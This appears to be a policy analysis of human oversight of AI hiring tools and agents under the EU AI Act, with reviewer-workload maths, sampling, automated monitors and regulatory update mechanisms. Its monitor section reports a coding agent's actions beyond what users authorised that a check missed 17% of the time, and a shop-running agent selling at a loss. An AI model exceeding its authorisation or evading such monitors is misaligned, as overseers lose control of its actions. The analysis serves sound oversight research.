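A specialist vendor is better equipped than an employer, but it often builds on a model it cannot inspect. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), including staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, studied this case in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They turned Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and its list of required documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. In their example, another company's language model extracts information from CVs, scores applicants and helps produce a shortlist,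 and a recruiter makes the final decision.

A vendor can answer many of the questions on Article 14 from its own plans, such as who oversees the system, at which stage, and what happens to applications already processed when someone presses the stop button. The harder questions depend on how the model works:

- What helps an overseer to interpret a score correctly?
- If the model writes the explanations, how does the vendor deal with the risk that they are unreliable?
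- Can the system recognise an uncertain case and withhold its score?
- Which anomalies must reach the overseer, and how?

The question about explanations matters most for a CV tool. A language model's explanation of a score can be fluent yet have little to do with how the model arrived at it. Suppose it gives an applicant 5 out of 10 and cites a lack of leadership experience. The vendor deletes only a two-year career break from the CV, and the score rises to 7. The career break evidently mattered, but a recruiter who read only the explanation would have checked the applicant's leadership experience instead. Vendors can run such tests without seeing inside the model, but not for every applicant and every possible factor, and they have to repeat them whenever the provider updates the model.

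The Act gives vendors limited help. A model's provider must keep detailed documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's body for general-purpose models, and for national authorities, but vendors that build on the model receive only a high-level part of it. Punzi and colleagues find that the voluntary code of practice for model providers largely follows the same limits. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on the information and technical access that the vendor needs, but a small vendor has little bargaining power against a large AI company. The AI Office can recommend standard terms for these agreements but has not yet published any.

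A vendor can get more evidence from an open model, which it can run and examine itself, but many vendors prefer closed models because they tend to perform better. Feasibility therefore depends partly on a commercial choice, and a vendor that cannot explain its scores could reasonably be told to choose a different model. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested their questions with users, so it is unknown whether recruiters catch more errors when a vendor has answered all 488.

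### How many reviewers an agent needs

Agents raise a different difficulty, the number of things to oversee, but coverage is again the easiest test to pass. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but that not all are high-risk. An agent that orders office supplies is not normally high-risk. If an agent finds, writes to, interviews and ranks candidates, the European Commission would assess those linked actions together, as it would the modules of a ranking tool.

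Feasibility depends on the workload:

reviewers needed = (actions per day × minutes per action) / (60 × review hours per person per day)

Suppose a hiring agent takes 2,000 actions a day, and a reviewer can concentrate on checking for six hours.

| What people review | Minutes per action | Hours of review per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1 | 33 | 5.6 |
| Every action | 5 | 167 | 28 |
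| The 5% of actions with the most serious consequences | 5 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

A single reviewer checking every action would have about 11 seconds for each. An employer that hired 28 reviewers would have little reason to use the agent. Organisations are also not set up for this kind of oversight. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on public bodies whose oversight relies on occasional approvals and separate compliance units, while agents run continuously and across departments.

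Overseeing an AI agent becomes manageable when people have to approve only its serious actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes pausing the agent for approval as a direct way to implement Article 14. During the pause, a responsible person sees what the agent has done so far and decides whether it may continue. Whether the pause has any effect depends on how people handle the requests.

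The best figures on human oversight of AI agents come from software development. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

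A 93% approval rate is consistent with careful checking, since most of the requests may have been fine. Testing whether people check would require requests with known faults. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users still pay attention and move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But programmers can usually test and undo an agent's work, whereas a recruiter cannot take back a rejection that an applicant has already read.

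Even someone who carefully approves each of an agent's actions can miss harm that shows only in the overall pattern. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar. Over a week, most of the declined requests turn out to come from students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor would never have wanted that, but could not have seen it by reviewing any single refusal.

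Something similar happened when Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop in 2025. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, the agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. No single sale did much damage, but the shop lost money.

### The five abilities at an agent's speed

The table applies the five abilities in Article 14(4) to the hiring agent that takes 2,000 actions a day. These assessments are again inferences from the text.

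| Ability | What remains of it |
|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Partly: people can follow totals and trends, but not each action |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Fully on paper, since a warning still fits on the screen |
| Interpret the output | Partly: single log entries are readable, but a long chain of actions is hard to follow |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation | Only for actions that wait for approval or that someone can undo |
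| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Usually the halt, but not always the safe state |

The ability to override is weakened most, because an agent creates thousands of situations that nobody sees in time to intervene. Stopping an agent is easier, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an emergency stop triggered by particular events works only if someone has foreseen those events, and that undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. If the hiring agent is stopped partway through its work, for example, it may already have invited half the shortlist to interview without contacting the rest.

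The Act qualifies all five abilities with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could argue that overseeing every action isn't appropriate or proportionate because most are minor. That is reasonable for calendar entries but not for rejections, so the provider would have to sort the agent's actions by their consequences. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly reads Article 14 as requiring the form of oversight to be chosen case by case, and finds that no existing technical infrastructure for controlling agents does this.

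Gardhouse and colleagues see a further gap. The provider must identify oversight measures, but in their view the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to carry them out. This seems too pessimistic, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, which have to describe the oversight measures. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing" those measures, which implies that they will implement them. Still, an employer could exploit the doubt until a court settles it, and agents need more elaborate measures than a weekly review of some files.

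### Limits set in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that people do more of the oversight before the agent starts. The person responsible writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should respect, and when it must hand a case to a human. After each period of use, that person inspects what happened and revises the document. For the hiring agent, it might include these rules:

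- The agent may answer questions and arrange interviews.
- It may not reject anyone or contact an applicant's current employer.
- It must pass a case to a recruiter if an applicant mentions a disability or complains.
- It must alert the personnel department if invitations to any group fall well below those to others.

A ban on rejecting applicants applies to all 2,000 actions without taking up a reviewer's time. If the ban is a plain-language instruction, it works only if the agent follows it. Removing the agent's access to the rejection function ensures that the agent cannot use it. Baum and colleagues therefore combine training the agent to follow the rules with restrictions inside the software and controls outside it.

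This method is weak where it relies on foresight, since the professor in Baum and colleagues' example would not have thought to write a rule about students until after many refusals. They accept this, so they make inspection and revision part of the method. They also hold the person who set the limits answerable for what the agent does, even without fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. This is a moral claim and not a rule of the AI Act, but an employer could adopt it by naming one manager who must explain the agent's conduct.

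Limits set in advance would probably not satisfy Article 14 on their own, because it requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. Baum and colleagues' scheme also has rules for handing cases over to a person during operation, so that recruiters spend their time on the cases most likely to need them.

### Samples and automated monitors

Employers can also review a random sample. If 1% of the hiring agent's actions are wrong, it makes 20 errors a day. Checking 50 random actions a day takes a reviewer just over four hours at five minutes each. The reviewer then has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one error on a given day and a 92% chance within five days. If the reviewer recognises only 40% of the errors they see, the chance of spotting at least one within five days falls to 63%.

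Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring fault within a week or two, but by then the agent will have made well over 100 errors. Sampling suits actions that someone can correct later, such as sending a badly worded email. It is a poor safeguard for rejections, and it will not expose discrimination unless the reviewer also compares groups.

An automated monitor can check every action and alert a person to the doubtful ones. Gaube and colleagues include such warning systems among the technology that can support overseers. If the monitor flagged 80% of the 20 wrong actions and 2% of the 1,980 right ones, it would produce 16 justified alerts and about 40 false alarms. One reviewer could check all 56 in less than five hours. More than a quarter of the flagged actions would be real errors, compared with one in 100 of all the agent's actions. If the alert comes before the action takes effect, the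 reviewer can still prevent the harm.

Real monitors also miss unauthorised actions. Anthropic tested an automated check that can replace many of its coding agent's requests for permission. The check missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. These rates may not apply to hiring, where it is harder to say which actions are wrong.

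### Whether people over-trust the monitor

A reviewer who relies on a monitor may come to treat a lack of alerts as proof that the agent has made no mistakes. This is automation bias again, but the reviewer now trusts the monitor too much rather than the agent. In the example, four wrong actions a day produce no alert, so the reviewer has no reason to look for them.

The bias can also be subtler. Baum and Laux warn that a tool may shape how people see cases. In their example, after long use of an alarm system in an intensive care unit, a doctor's own sense of which patients are in danger follows the system's predictions, even when the doctor overrules an alarm.

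The employer could add a second layer of oversight, as with CV tools, and a compliance officer who checks that both layers work. It could also keep testing the monitor. Random checks of actions that raised no alert take little effort but are slow, because at 50 a day a reviewer would find one of the monitor's misses only about every ten days. Planting errors would measure the miss rate much faster. The employer can also choose a monitor that uses a different model from the agent, since two copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors.

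None of this removes the bias, but the realistic alternative for an agent this busy is a human reviewer with 11 seconds per action, who would hardly do better. A monitor is preferable if the employer measures its miss rate and has people review serious decisions even when the monitor approves them.

### When oversight is not feasible

Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Once the duties apply, a provider therefore may not lawfully sell a high-risk system that nobody can oversee effectively, although the Act does not say so explicitly. But a vendor of hiring tools assesses for itself whether its system meets the requirement, and it has a strong incentive to find that oversight is feasible.

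The workload formula would make that judgement easier to check. Suppose the employer wants the agent to reject applicants, and 800 of the agent's 2,000 daily actions are rejections. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 67 hours a day, or 11 reviewers. If an authority asked and found that the employer had only two, it could conclude that the employer was either not reviewing the rejections or spending less than a minute on each.

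Instead of refusing to use the agent at all, the employer could let it arrange interviews and answer questions but leave rejections to recruiters, though this would give up some of the savings. Refusing can also do harm if the agent would have treated applicants more fairly than hurried recruiters do. An employer that makes this argument should have to support it with results for each group of applicants, because nobody will check the agent's individual decisions.

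## Ways to keep the rules up to date

A vendor can replace the model in a CV-screening tool overnight, while the AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law. Legislatures can narrow that gap by leaving the detail to bodies that work faster, committing to review a law, or tying a duty to an event instead of a date. Most of these methods make the rules less predictable or move decisions away from elected legislators.

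### Broad duties with the detail in standards

The AI Act leaves most of its technical detail to harmonised standards, as EU product law has done since 1985. If vendors move from ranking tools to hiring agents, the standards bodies can revise the standard on human oversight while Article 14 stays the same.

The method has a long record in fields such as machinery and toys, where engineers largely agree on what to test. The AI standards are late, and nobody has yet had to revise one quickly, so the method's speed is unproven for AI. Its democratic drawbacks are clearer. Private organisations write the standards, company experts do much of the drafting, and readers have usually had to pay for the text. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for two non-profit groups that wanted free access to standards on toys (*Public.Resource.Org*, C-588/21 P). It held that harmonised standards form part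 of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

Article 41, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" as a fallback if two conditions are met. First, the standards bodies must have refused the Commission's request, missed the deadline, neglected fundamental rights or delivered something other than what it asked for. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, with none likely within a reasonable period. Following the specifications gives a provider the same presumption of compliance as following a standard. A provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

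The missed deadlines already seem to meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because the draft standard on human oversight has been through its public enquiry and the Commission could hardly argue that no standard is expected soon. The fallback is therefore better suited to cases where no standard is coming than to cases where one is very late. It could also make vendors do the work twice, since the Commission must repeal its specifications once a standard covers the same requirements. The Commission has adopted such specifications elsewhere, for instance in 2022 for high-risk diagnostic tests such as those for HIV.

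### Adding a high-risk use

Article 7 lets the Commission add or modify uses in Annex III through a delegated act, which can change limited parts of a statute without a new law. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed.

The first limit matters most. Annex III covers AI used to price life and health insurance but not home insurance. The Commission could probably add home insurance, because access to essential private services is one of the eight areas. Companion chatbots for teenagers fit none of the areas, so adding them would take an ordinary law, however harmful they turned out to be.

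A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. Either can also revoke the delegated power. Even with a year of preparation, this process would be much quicker than passing the original Act, though not necessarily quicker than legislation that lawmakers are determined to pass. The Digital Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force.

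The Commission can also remove a use from the list, but only if the use no longer poses significant risks and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. The July 2026 amendment added another power that can only reduce duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where AI in regulated products need not meet some of the AI Act's requirements because other product law already protects people equally well.

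Article 7 has little track record so far, since adding a use to the high-risk list would have no practical effect on vendors before December 2027. The postponement may also weaken it later by delaying evidence of harm. The Commission must consider, among other criteria, whether a use has already caused harm, as shown for example by reports to national authorities. Much of this evidence would come from monitoring and incident reports that depend on the high-risk duties being in force.

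### Reviews and expiry dates

Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act on a schedule. Every year, the Commission must assess whether the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices need changing. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether Annex III needs new areas. A report on the Act as a whole is due a year later.

Legislators postponed the duties but kept the original review dates. Under the original timetable, the 2028 report could have drawn on two years of experience with hiring tools. Now it can draw on only eight months. It will have no experience to draw on for AI in medical devices, because those duties begin on the day the report is due.

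A review also changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. In recital 10 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's legislators cite the yearly review duty when they explain the ban on AI-generated intimate images. The Commission carries out the reviews, but it did not propose the ban. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service, shows that the Council and Parliament's committees added it.

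A sunset clause puts more pressure on the legislature, because the law expires unless legislators renew it. France used one in 2023, before the Paris Olympics, when it allowed police and transport operators to test software that scans video footage for suspicious events. The trial was to end in March 2025, and the law required an independent evaluation. The evaluators found that the software was better at spotting people in forbidden areas than at spotting abandoned luggage. Parliament voted to extend the trial anyway, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had too little to do with the bill that contained it.

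Legislators often renew laws that have expiry dates, whatever the evidence. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

Sunset clauses suit permissions better than protections. If the duty to oversee hiring tools expired automatically, companies that disliked it would only have to block its renewal. The transitional exemption for tools that private employers already use is a better candidate. It has no end date, and if it had one, vendors would have to argue for keeping it.

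### Guidelines and codes of practice

Guidelines are easier to change than any of these, because the Commission can issue and revise them without a vote in Parliament. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its November 2025 proposal listed a dozen sets in preparation, including one on what counts as a substantial modification. In principle, the Commission can use guidelines to respond to new products within months, although those on high-risk classification are already late. Guidelines also do not bind the courts, so a vendor that relies on them can still turn out to be wrong.

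A code of practice brings companies and outside experts into the drafting. The best-known example under the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models. Independent experts led the work, which had nearly 1,000 participants and took about ten months. They finished in July 2025, more than two months late but three weeks before the duties took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

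That is a much better record than the standards have, but the code was easier to produce because it addressed a handful of large companies. It also offers less to companies that sign it. The European Union's legislators note in recital 41 that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of compliance. The same amendment removed the Commission's power to make such codes generally valid across the EU by its own act, so companies can still choose not to sign.

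### Testing under supervision

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a product under an authority's supervision before selling it. Under Article 57, the company and the authority agree on a plan, which can include trials with real users. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face fines under the Act for breaches during the trial, but it remains liable for damage. At the end it receives a report that it can use as evidence of compliance.

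Each member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the 2024 text required. The European Commission's AI Office may also set one up for the systems it supervises, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission expected the first EU-level sandbox to open in 2028.

Sandboxes speed up learning more than law-making. The UK's financial regulator opened one for financial technology in 2016, and a study by the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it. This benefits the firms but doesn't show that customers were safer or that the regulator wrote better rules. Officials who spend months helping a company may also become reluctant to find fault with it.

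A sandbox could produce evidence about human oversight that is otherwise hard to get. The vendor of a CV-screening tool could run it with 30 recruiters from several employers, plant errors among invented applications and measure how many the recruiters catch. The authority could then publish the results for the experts who write the standard. Article 57 does not require such a trial, so the authority would have to insist on it in the sandbox plan.

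Such trials use sensitive information about people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, welcomed the EU-level sandbox in a joint opinion. But they also asked for data protection authorities to take a direct part in supervision (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), and the final law provides for this where a trial involves personal data.

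### A condition or a date

The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have started the high-risk duties for hiring tools six months after the Commission confirmed that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. The adopted law drops that condition and starts the duties on 2 December 2027.

With a conditional start, companies do not have to comply before they can find out how, and legislators do not have to pass another law each time a standard is late. The duties can also start early if work on the standards goes well.

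It is unclear how much earlier the duties would have started. The condition could have brought the date forward for hiring tools only if the Commission had adopted its decision before 2 June 2027. If the standard on human oversight takes effect in July 2027, a Commission that waited for it would have missed that deadline, and the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 under either system. They could have started sooner only if the Commission had accepted something less, such as its own guidelines, which the proposal allowed because it did not define "adequate".

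That vagueness was also a weakness. A vendor would have had to guess when the Commission would be satisfied, and might then have had only six months to finish its conformity assessment. The Commission would in effect have decided when a law passed by Parliament and the Council began to apply. The condition also gave companies that wanted more time a reason to let the standards run late, since their experts help write them.

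The legislature chose fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release on the vote in March 2026. Parliament adopted that position by 569 votes to 45. The Council had already settled on the same dates, and in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland called a fixed extension essential for legal certainty. There was support from outside as well:

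- FESI, a sporting goods industry federation, had asked legislators to remove the condition, the European Outdoor Group reports.
- The data protection bodies questioned whether a moveable deadline undermined legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, although they also worried about what any delay would mean for fundamental rights.

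Companies and privacy regulators disagreed about much else, but both disliked the condition. Support for the whole package had weakened by June, when the European Parliament gave it final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

A fixed date holds only if legislators are willing to keep it. The 2024 text also had one, and legislators postponed it days before it arrived. They call on the Commission in recital 40 to have standards and guidance ready in time, but the Commission faces no consequences if it doesn't. If the standards are late again, companies will be able to cite the earlier postponement when they ask for more time.

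A narrower condition might have combined some of the advantages. For example, the duty could have started nine months after the Official Journal cited a standard on human oversight, and no later than December 2027. Anyone could have checked whether the standard had been cited, and the Commission would have had less room to decide what counts as ready. Companies' experts would still have had a reason to work slowly, but only until the final date.

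### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review planned changes to a medical device in advance. Normally the maker needs a new review, which can take months, before it makes a significant change. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes in its first application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

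An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software shows medical staff, including non-specialists, how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The example plan below, for a similar device, uses invented figures but has the three parts set out in the FDA's guidance.

1. **Description of the changes.** The maker may retrain the model on more scans of adults. It may not extend the device to children or have it diagnose disease.
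2. **Protocol for making and testing them.** The maker keeps scans from 400 patients that it never uses for training. A new version must produce usable pictures for at least 95% of all patients and at least 90% of patients with obesity, who are harder to scan.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker explains what could go wrong, such as a version that improves on average but gets worse for one group, and how the tests would reveal it.

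Suppose the original version produces usable pictures for 380 of the 400 patients, or 95%, and the retrained version does so for 384, or 96%. But among the 80 patients with obesity, the number falls from 74 to 68, or from 92.5% to 85%. The new version passes the overall test but fails the test for that group, so the maker cannot release it under the plan. The maker has to improve the model or apply for a new review.

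The method saves time and keeps the outside check, because the regulator sees the limits and tests before the new version reaches patients. Its track record is still short, though, and its weakness is that the FDA must judge changes nobody has made yet. A plan that is too broad lets the maker alter the device a great deal without another review, while one that is too narrow saves little time.

Under a similar rule in the AI Act, changes planned in the first conformity assessment do not require a new one. The vendor of a CV-screening tool could plan to retrain the model every month on newer applications, and rule out changes such as scoring recorded interviews. Before each release, the vendor could test the new version on 2,000 applications that experienced recruiters have rated, and check the impact ratio among the top scorers for each job.

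Each update should always be compared with the version the vendor first assessed. If each monthly update was allowed to be half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, the tool could lose 12 points in two years without failing a test.

Three differences make the method weaker for hiring. The FDA approves a device maker's plan, whereas the CV vendor writes its own plan, assesses it and declares that it complies. Experts can tell whether a heart image is usable, but nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The recruiters who rated the test applications may also share the tool's bias.

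Updates can also change whether human oversight helps. Recruiters who improve the results of one version of a hiring tool may add more errors than they correct once the tool becomes more accurate. A plan for a hiring tool should therefore require retesting the recruiters after any large change in accuracy. An ultrasound plan that tests only the software would leave out this step.

With those additions, the method could work reasonably well for routine retraining of the CV tool. An authority could require vendors to file their plans and test results, then examine a random sample instead of having to approve every plan.

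### Duties that start at a threshold

Legislators can also write a duty in advance that takes effect when a product becomes powerful or widespread enough. Under the Digital Services Act, the strictest duties apply to a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU four months after the Commission designates it.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

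Laws that use a compute threshold need no new vote when a stronger model appears, but the threshold can become outdated. The technology industry group CCIA called the EU's threshold outdated in November 2025 and wanted legislators to raise it (Euronews, 2025). As developers spend more on training, a fixed threshold covers more models, including some that are no longer exceptional.

But the threshold can also become too high. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 2^(24 / 8) = 8 in two years. A model that once needed 10^25 calculations could then reach the same performance with about 1.25 × 10^24 and no longer fall under the presumption. The Commission can lower the threshold by delegated act, so it does not have to stay too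 high for long, and can also designate models below it.

Computing power is a poor measure of the risk of hiring tools, since a simple model can discriminate against many people. The number of people a tool scores would be a better measure. A law could, for instance, require an outside assessment once a vendor's tool scores more than a million applicants a year. Vendors might split their products to stay below the threshold, so the law would have to count tools built on the same model together.

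### The British proposal for an international agreement

All these methods work within one legal system, but vendors sell across borders. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

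A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September. Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Governments can agree on principles more quickly than on binding rules. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, but it created no duties for companies. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China and the EU, which regulate AI very differently, so the Compact will probably be general too. The Compact could still help if governments used it to agree on a common form for reporting incidents, because each would then learn from failures elsewhere. The risk for people in Britain is that the government delays domestic duties while it waits for an international text that adds little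 to them.

### Who gains power when rules change faster

Critics can object that flexible rules shift decisions from elected legislators to officials, standards bodies and the companies with the staff to influence both. The table shows that the extent of this shift varies widely.

| Device in EU law | Who decides | What elected bodies can do |
|---|---|---|
| New high-risk use | The Commission | Parliament or the Council can block it or revoke the power |
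| Common specifications | The Commission, with a committee of national officials | Parliament can comment but not block |
| Harmonised standard | Private standards bodies; the Commission decides whether to cite it | Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission then decides |
| Guidelines | The Commission | No veto, but courts need not follow them |
| Planned updates to a CV tool | The vendor | Nothing directly; an authority can ask for the file |

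The objection is strongest at the bottom of the table, where a private company decides and hardly anyone sees the result, and weakest for new high-risk uses, where elected bodies keep a veto.

The Digital Omnibus also shows what a full legislative process can add. The Commission proposed that providers who consider their system exempt from the high-risk class should no longer have to register it. The EDPB and EDPS warned that this would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim undeserved exemptions, and Parliament and the Council kept the duty in a simpler form. If the Commission had been able to make the change alone, the warning might have had no effect. The Commission also prepared no impact assessment, on the ground that its amendments were technical, even though they included postponing nearly every high-risk duty. Officials can therefore describe changes as technical even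 when they matter a great deal to the people affected.

But companies also influence slow law-making. They lobbied on the AI Act, and while a rule is missing or outdated, vendors decide for themselves how well recruiters can oversee their tools. Legislatures should decide whether employers may let software reject people and what rights applicants then have, because these are political questions. Experts can decide, and later revise, how many planted errors a vendor should use to test recruiters, provided they publish the evidence and someone other than the vendor can challenge it.

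Legislators can also make it easier to add protection than to remove it. Article 7 does this to some extent, because the Commission can drop a use from the list only if overall protection does not fall. The same principle could apply to planned updates, so that a vendor could tighten its tests at any time but would need an authority's consent to loosen them.
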